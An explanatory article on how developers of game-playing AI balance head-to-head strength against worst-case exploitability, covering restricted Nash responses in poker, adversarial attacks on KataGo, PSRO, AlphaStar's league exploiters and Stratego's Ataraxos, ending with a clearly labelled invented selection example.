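In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors and poker, no agent can be both impossible to exploit and as good as possible against weak players. The best response to a poker player who folds too often is to bluff frequently, but a different opponent could profit by calling those bluffs. Methods such as restricted Nash responses let developers choose how much exploitability to accept in return for larger winnings from a particular kind of opponent.

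The CFR-BR agent also loses because its abstraction hides differences that its training opponent can see, which Davis suggests makes it too cautious. A more detailed abstraction reduces this problem. CFR and CFR-BR conflict only when the agent can't represent an equilibrium. When Johanson and colleagues ran both methods without abstraction in the two-round version of hold'em, both approached an equilibrium.

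Ganzfried and colleagues found that purification, a simple change that makes an agent always take its most probable action, can improve an abstract strategy's results without necessarily making its worst case worse. They argue that many rare actions in an abstract equilibrium come from the abstraction or from incomplete training, and that others mainly protect against exploitation by opponents who may not exist. A program that used purification won the total-bankroll event for two-player no-limit hold'em in 2010.

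Another test used 1.5 million random games in which each player had four options but the agent planned with only three. Against an equilibrium strategy for the full game, purification helped in 17% of games, hurt in 11% and made no difference in the rest. Purification is risky because always taking the same action can make an agent predictable, but these results show that the equilibrium of a limited abstraction isn't necessarily the best strategy an agent can get from it.

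Tseng and colleagues say there is no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and worst-case performance in Go, which is easy to see if draws are impossible. A perfect player in the winning seat wins every game, so it can't do better against weak opponents. In the losing seat, every move loses against perfect play, so the player can choose the move most likely to confuse a weak opponent without worsening its worst case. Chess is a little different because a risky move in a drawn position may win more often against weak players than a safe one.

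Trained networks are far from perfect, however, and the defence that Tseng and colleagues tested over nine rounds did weaken ordinary play. At 4,096 visits per move, the final network lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo, which corresponds to about 115 Elo points. The researchers had chosen the share of games against the attacker after early experiments suggested that it would not weaken the network. They also turned off several features of KataGo's usual training, such as handicap games, to simplify the experiment, so it's unclear how much of the lost strength was due to the defence itself.

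If ordinary opponents play like the original KataGo, the defended network wins 34% of its games against them and the original wins 50%, which puts the defended network 16 points behind. Under the strongest known attack on each at 4,096 visits, the defended network loses 59% of its games and the original loses 97%, which puts the defended network 38 points ahead. The two networks therefore break even when attackers make up 16 / (16 + 38), or about 30%, of games. For a program that will play only humans, the break-even share is probably close to zero, since either network should beat almost everyone who doesn't know an exploit.

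The trade-off in Go therefore seems to come from limited training and imperfect networks, not from the game itself, but a developer choosing between two finished agents still has to accept it.

### Three or more players and shared interests

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a fixed result against every opponent, so worst-case exploitability loses its clear meaning.

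Li and colleagues define exploitability for any number of players, n, as the average amount a player could gain by changing strategy alone:

e(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i. The result is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the scores uᵢ(π) cancel and the formula gives the usual exploitability.

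Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two gives 1 point to each of them. If all three always choose heads, nobody can gain by switching alone, so e(π) is zero. But if the other two players both switch to tails, an agent that keeps choosing heads loses 2 points in every game. An agent that chooses at random still differs from two matching opponents half of the time, so it loses 1 point per game on average. No strategy can guarantee a better average, even though each player's average score is zero when everyone chooses at random.

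In a game with several equilibria, an agent that is safe among copies of itself can do badly among agents from another training run, even if those agents don't plan together against it. They may have learned different habits.

Shared interests cause a similar problem with only two players. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each keeps left or right. Both score 1 if they each keep to their own left or each keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. Two agents that always keep left form an equilibrium, and so do two that always keep right. Each pair has an exploitability of zero by Li and colleagues' formula, but an agent from one pair scores 0 with an agent from the other. Judging an agent by its worst possible partner is also odd here, because a partner who deliberately chose the wrong side would lose as much as the agent.

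In these games, a developer can still measure an agent's results with particular groups of players and train some of those players to make it do badly. The developer has to specify how many players are attacking, whether they can coordinate and what they are trying to achieve. When the players share interests, results with many independently trained partners are usually more informative than results with a partner trained to cause harm.

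## How developers weigh the two measures in training and selection

Comparing two finished agents by their break-even share requires a result under attack for both, which few developers have. The training procedure often favours one of the two measures long before anyone chooses between finished agents, because it determines which opponents a network practises against and which copies the developer keeps.

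### Win-rate gates

DeepMind used head-to-head win rates to select networks for AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program that learned entirely through self-play. The best network so far generated all the training games. Each new checkpoint played 400 games against that network and replaced it if the checkpoint won more than 55% of them.

The 55% threshold makes it less likely that a checkpoint passes by luck. If the games are independent, a checkpoint exactly as strong as the champion has only a 2% chance of passing. One that would win 55% of games in the long run passes a little less than half the time, and one that would win 60% almost always passes.

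But the gate compares each checkpoint only with the current champion. Suppose the champion is the agent that favours rock in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. An agent that always plays paper has a win rate of 62.5% against it, counting ties as half a win. The paper agent would pass the gate, and the champion's exploitability would rise from 0.25 to 1. An agent that always plays scissors would then replace it, followed by one that always plays rock, and the cycle would repeat forever. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, since each of these later challengers wins every game.

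A gate can also reject a safer agent, as it would have rejected the version of KataGo with the patch against the passing exploit.

DeepMind dropped the gate in AlphaZero, which trains a single network continually and always uses the latest version to generate games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The result suggests that strong play doesn't depend on a gate, but it is weak evidence about the gate's effect because the two programs also differed in other ways and the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

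Silver and colleagues removed the gate but didn't add a check on worst-case exploitability. They tested the finished agents head-to-head against leading programs, including the chess engine Stockfish, which won none of 100 games. Trained attackers later won about 90% of their games against AlphaZero agents in Go.

### Policy-space response oracles

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues proposed a training method that uses both kinds of comparison, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It keeps a growing population of policies for each player:

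1. The population starts with a single policy that acts at random.
2. The policies play each other, and the program records the average scores in a table.
3. From this table, it computes a mix of policies. One option is the Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a policy from the population, as in Nash averaging.
4. A learning algorithm trains a new policy for each player to beat opponents drawn from the mix.
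5. The new policies join the population, and the process repeats from step 2.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the mix matters. Suppose the population starts with a policy that always plays rock. The best response is to always play paper, which is also the equilibrium of these two policies because paper beats rock. The best response to that is scissors. Once all three policies are in the table, the equilibrium gives each a third of the weight. No new policy can beat this mix, so training can stop instead of cycling through the same three policies.

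The final product is the mix. At the start of each game, the agent draws one policy from it and uses that policy throughout.

If step 3 finds an exact equilibrium and step 4 finds exact best responses, the method eventually reaches an equilibrium of the whole two-player zero-sum game, though it may have to add every possible strategy first. In large games, the new policies are attackers trained with limited budgets, so their failure to beat the mix is weak evidence that no other policy could.

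Lanctot and colleagues used both criteria to compare PSRO in Leduc poker with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), in which an agent learns to play the average of its own past strategies. NFSP ended up less exploitable, but PSRO and a faster parallel version of it won more against a fixed set of opponents made up of a random player and two agents trained with CFR. A developer's choice of training method would therefore have depended on the criterion.

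The best value for one setting depended on the measure too. The researchers gave every policy in the mix a minimum weight so that new policies would also train against opponents outside the equilibrium. Exploitability was lowest when they spread 40% of the weight evenly across the policies, but 10% worked best for winning against a fixed opponent.

They also checked whether a developer could keep only the newest policy instead of the whole mix. In a laser tag game, they paired agents from different training runs and measured how far their combined score fell below that of agents trained together. With the full mix, the drop was 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0% on three maps. With only the newest policy, it was 14.7%, 27% and 11.8%, so discarding the older ones made things worse on two maps. (Agents trained by ordinary independent learning lost 34% to 72%.)

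In the larger games that Rudolph and colleagues used, PSRO did poorly on exploitability.

### AlphaStar's league

To build AlphaStar, its program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind trained exploiters alongside the agents it wanted to produce. All of them started as imitations of human players and then learned by playing in a "league". DeepMind periodically added a frozen copy of each one to the league as a future opponent.

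KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes which agents trained against which. *TStarBot-X* (2020), about a smaller project modelled on AlphaStar, gives the number of agents.

| Role | Number | Trains against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one for each StarCraft race | Itself and all frozen copies | To become the finished agent |
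| Main exploiter | 3 | The main agents | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | All frozen copies | To find weaknesses in the league as a whole |

When an exploiter adds a copy of itself to the league, the training program can reset the exploiter to the original imitation of human play. The exploiter then has to learn an attack again and may find a different weakness. Its frozen copy stays in the league, so the main agents keep practising against the old attack.

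Only the main agents' play matters in the end, so an exploiter can be useful even if it loses to all the others. A rule that required a minimum win rate would discard such an agent.

For AlphaStar's first matches against professionals, DeepMind (2019) used a Nash distribution of agents from the league, a mix like the one in PSRO. The later version used a single main agent for each race. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, it reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

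That rating is a head-to-head result for the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the exploiters contributed to AlphaStar's strength or how often a new attacker would win. The exploiters probably missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave each exploiter a particular goal and found that this made them much better at finding flaws than AlphaStar's exploiters.

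An exploiter's results during training are also poor evidence of how exploitable the finished agent is. The main agents learn to beat that exploiter but may still lose to a new one, as happened after Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of adversarial training.

Leagues also require a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* could generate games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and used a smaller league of one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters.

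### Setting the trade-off in advance

Unlike leagues and PSRO, the restricted Nash response lets a developer specify how much ordinary performance to give up for a better worst case. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed it in 2007 in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. The method requires a model of the opponents the agent will usually meet, such as a strategy estimated from past games.

The method changes the game by adding a hidden coin flip at the start. With probability λ, the opponent has to play like the model, and otherwise the opponent can play in any way. The agent can't see which case it is in. An equilibrium strategy for this modified game maximizes

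λ × (score against the model) + (1 − λ) × (score against a best response)

With λ = 0, the method produces an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with λ = 1, it produces a best response to the model. If every attacker is perfect, 1 − λ is the share of attackers in the break-even formula. The method searches all possible strategies, whereas the formula compares two finished agents.

Suppose the model always plays rock.

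| λ | Restricted Nash response | Score against rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

The middle strategy wins two thirds as much as always playing paper and is one third as exploitable. Playing the uniform strategy in two thirds of games and paper in the rest would be as exploitable as the middle strategy but win only half as much, 1/3 per game.

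Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability can win more from the model. Call the restricted Nash response π and the model m. Let v be the value of the game and ε the most that π can fall short of it. Any other strategy π′ that can fall short by at most ε gets at least v − ε against the unrestricted opponent, which is exactly what π gets. Since π is a best response in the modified game,

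λ × u(π, m) + (1 − λ) × (v − ε) ≥ λ × u(π′, m) + (1 − λ) × (v − ε)

The second terms cancel, so π scores at least as well against the model as π′ does.

An earlier proposal also aimed to pick the strategy that wins the most against the model among those that can lose at most ε. Johanson and colleagues note that computing this strategy directly was infeasible even in moderately large games. A restricted Nash response only requires solving one modified game, which took them less than a day on a single processor for an abstraction of limit hold'em.

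Solving the game for many values of λ produced curves of winnings from the model plotted against exploitability. The curves rise steeply and then flatten out, so giving up a small part of the maximum winnings made the agent much less exploitable. A developer can use such a curve to find the point where further winnings would add too much exploitability.

They then built responses to seven poker programs, choosing λ so that each response was exploitable for about 100 mbb/g within the abstraction. The table compares four of these responses with approximate best responses to the same programs and with a near-equilibrium agent called CFR5. In each cell, the first number is the result against the program the response was built to beat, and the second is the average against the other seven opponents, both in mbb/g.

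| Program to beat | Approximate best response | Restricted Nash response | CFR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 / 58 |
| S1399 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 | 68 / 54 |

(The other opponents include CFR5 itself, which counts as a zero in the last column.)

The approximate best responses win the most from the programs they were built to beat but lose to the other opponents on average. The restricted Nash responses avoid those losses, but CFR5 still does better against the other opponents. Accepting smaller winnings to avoid those losses is a very good trade against S1399, whose weaknesses are similar to those of other programs in the set. Against A60, the restricted Nash response gives up almost three quarters of the possible winnings.

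Real opponents seldom match a model exactly, so Johanson and colleagues tested responses built for the program S1399 against S1239, a nearly identical program. The approximate best response won 75 mbb/g, 31 less than its counterpart built for S1239, while the restricted Nash response won 105 mbb/g, only 6 less than its counterpart.

They also tested the restricted Nash responses and the best responses on opponents that had played no part in building them. For each kind, an algorithm switched between the responses to four programs during 1,000-hand matches. Against two outside programs from the 2006 computer poker competition, the restricted Nash responses won more than CFR5 did, while the best responses did poorly. This is stronger evidence than the table, because a developer can't expect to have modelled the exact program an agent will face.

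The method's guarantee applies only to opponents within the abstraction, and exploitability in the full game can be much higher. The model may also be wrong because it comes from too few games. Johanson and Bowling later addressed this problem in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*.

Adversarial training of KataGo involves a similar choice about what share of training games to devote to known attacks, but it doesn't guarantee anything about worst-case performance.

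Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) deals with agents that can change strategy during a match. Such an agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and keeps a running total of its opponent's expected losses from mistakes. If the total is 2 units, the agent can play a strategy with an exploitability of up to 2 in the next game. An opponent who made the mistakes deliberately, to set a trap, can only win those 2 units back. This doesn't work in rock-paper-scissors, where no move loses to the uniform strategy on average, so the opponent never makes a mistake that the agent could exploit.

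### Stratego: a champion as the attacker

Computing a restricted Nash response requires solving a version of the game, which is infeasible for many games that researchers now study. In Stratego, for example, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways.

Ataraxos was the first program to outplay the best humans at Stratego. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained it by self-play and combined it with search, as they describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

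The match was partly a test for weaknesses. The researchers told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt, spread the 20 games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, cites another former world champion who considered a fixed strategy a large handicap.

That is a harder test than a series of single games against strangers. But it gives no useful lower bound on exploitability, because Niemeijer lost an average of 0.7 points a game. Twenty games are also very few for finding an exploit, since professionals studied with KataGo for years without finding the cyclic attack. Sokota and colleagues do not report estimating exploitability or training an attacker.

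They did pay attention to exploitability during training. Their method rewards randomness in the agent's choices and gradually reduces this reward. When they reduced it too quickly, the agent became predictable and often easy to exploit.

The developers of Ataraxos compared versions of it by head-to-head play. They measured Elo ratings against a fixed reference opponent and played 22 checkpoints from the training run against each other, with at least 2,000 games per pair. Later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones, and the developers used the networks from the end of the run. They warn that Elo is flawed for Stratego because good play involves so much randomness, which can shrink the margins between players.

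Head-to-head tests also guided the design of the search, which predicts how a game will continue by having the network play both sides. A penalty keeps the search's choices close to the network's own. Adding search with this penalty raised the network's rating from 2095 to 2218, but adding it without the penalty lowered the rating to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search without the penalty had overfitted to quirks of the network that other opponents don't share. Tests against the network itself might have missed this problem.

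DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, was the obvious opponent for Ataraxos. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says DeepNash was meant to learn an approximate Nash equilibrium, and evaluates it in games against other programs and human experts. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever was needed, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

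An indirect comparison with DeepNash favours Ataraxos. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, but its opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for exploits. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including one to Niemeijer. Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 championship. The two programs faced different opponents, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and these games are very weak evidence of which program is more exploitable.

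Human matches are also the main evidence for a program that plays Generals.io, a strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that the program ranked first on a public ladder every week for two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first of these players had 256 games to look for weaknesses, many more than Niemeijer had.

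Other recent papers report how agents perform against trained attackers as well as in head-to-head matches. With match results alone, Rubin would have found ByteRL and the search agent almost equal, and Holeček and Lisý would have missed the reversal in Battleship.

A university group could probably afford a similar test of Ataraxos. Its code is public, and even an attack that cost as much as the original training would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices.

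### A combined selection procedure

The procedure below combines the practices described so far. None of these studies used all of it, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better choices than a simpler one.

1. **Screen by head-to-head play.** Alternate seats, include opponents from outside the training run, and drop only the agents that are too far behind to be worth attacking.
2. **Attack each finalist with an equal budget.** Use the same algorithm, compute and number of attempts, and give each finalist the search settings it will have after release.
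3. **Compare losses and attack costs.** Record the best attacker's win rate and how much compute the quickest attacker needed to start winning.
4. **Retest after every patch.** Play the patched agent against the old version, train the old attackers further, and train a fresh attacker from scratch.
5. **Run a final test.** Use an attacker that played no part in training, patching or choosing the agent.

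Developers screen agents by head-to-head win rate first because testing exploitability with attacks takes a lot of computation, but a strict screen can remove the agent that is hardest to exploit. In Holeček and Lisý's Battleship study, the hardest agents to exploit would have failed any screen that required them to beat the leading agent.

The break-even formula gives a less arbitrary cut-off. A robust agent's advantage under attack can't exceed 100 percentage points. If attackers play a share p of the games, a robust agent that is more than 100 × p / (1 − p) points behind in ordinary games will therefore have a lower overall win rate than its rival. The cut-off is about 11 points if p is 10%, and 25 points if p is 20%.

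### Two hypothetical finalists

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer expects attackers to account for 10% to 20% of games. The screen leaves two finalists, X and Y, which play 2,000 games against each other. The developer then trains five attackers against each finalist, using 100 GPU-days per attacker.

| Invented results | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in the direct match | 54% | 46% |
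| Best attacker's win rate | 85% | 60% |
| Compute before the quickest attacker won half of its games | 10 GPU-days | 80 GPU-days |

If ordinary opponents play like X, X wins 50% of ordinary games and Y wins 46%. Against attackers, X wins 15% and Y wins 40%. Y is 4 points behind in ordinary games and 25 points ahead under attack, so the two agents win equally often overall when attackers make up 4 / (4 + 25), or about 14%, of opponents. If 10% of opponents were attackers, X would win 46.5% of all its games and Y would win 45.4%.

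But X may attract more attackers than Y, because the exploit against X took an eighth as much compute to find as the one against Y. If attackers play 20% of X's games and 10% of Y's, X's overall win rate falls to 43.0%, while Y's stays at 45.4%.

A weakness that is easy to find may also be easy to fix, as KataGo's passing exploit was, so the developer patches both agents before choosing between them. Each patched agent wins 50% of 2,000 games against its old version, so any loss of strength is probably small.

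| Invented results after the patch | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Best old attacker's win rate | 2% | 3% |
| Best win rate after new attacks with the same budget | 80% | 52% |

If the developer reran only the old attackers, they would conclude that both patches had worked and release X, the stronger agent in ordinary games. But the new attacks show that X is almost as easy to beat as before. With the same shares of attackers, patched X would win 44.0% of its games and patched Y 46.2%, so the developer picks Y.

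For the final test, a colleague who hasn't seen the earlier attacks trains an attacker against Y with a different algorithm. This attacker wins 58% of its games, and the developer should publish that figure, rather than the 3% or the 52%, along with the attacker's budget. Training Y against this attacker might improve Y further, but the next version would need a different attacker for its final test.
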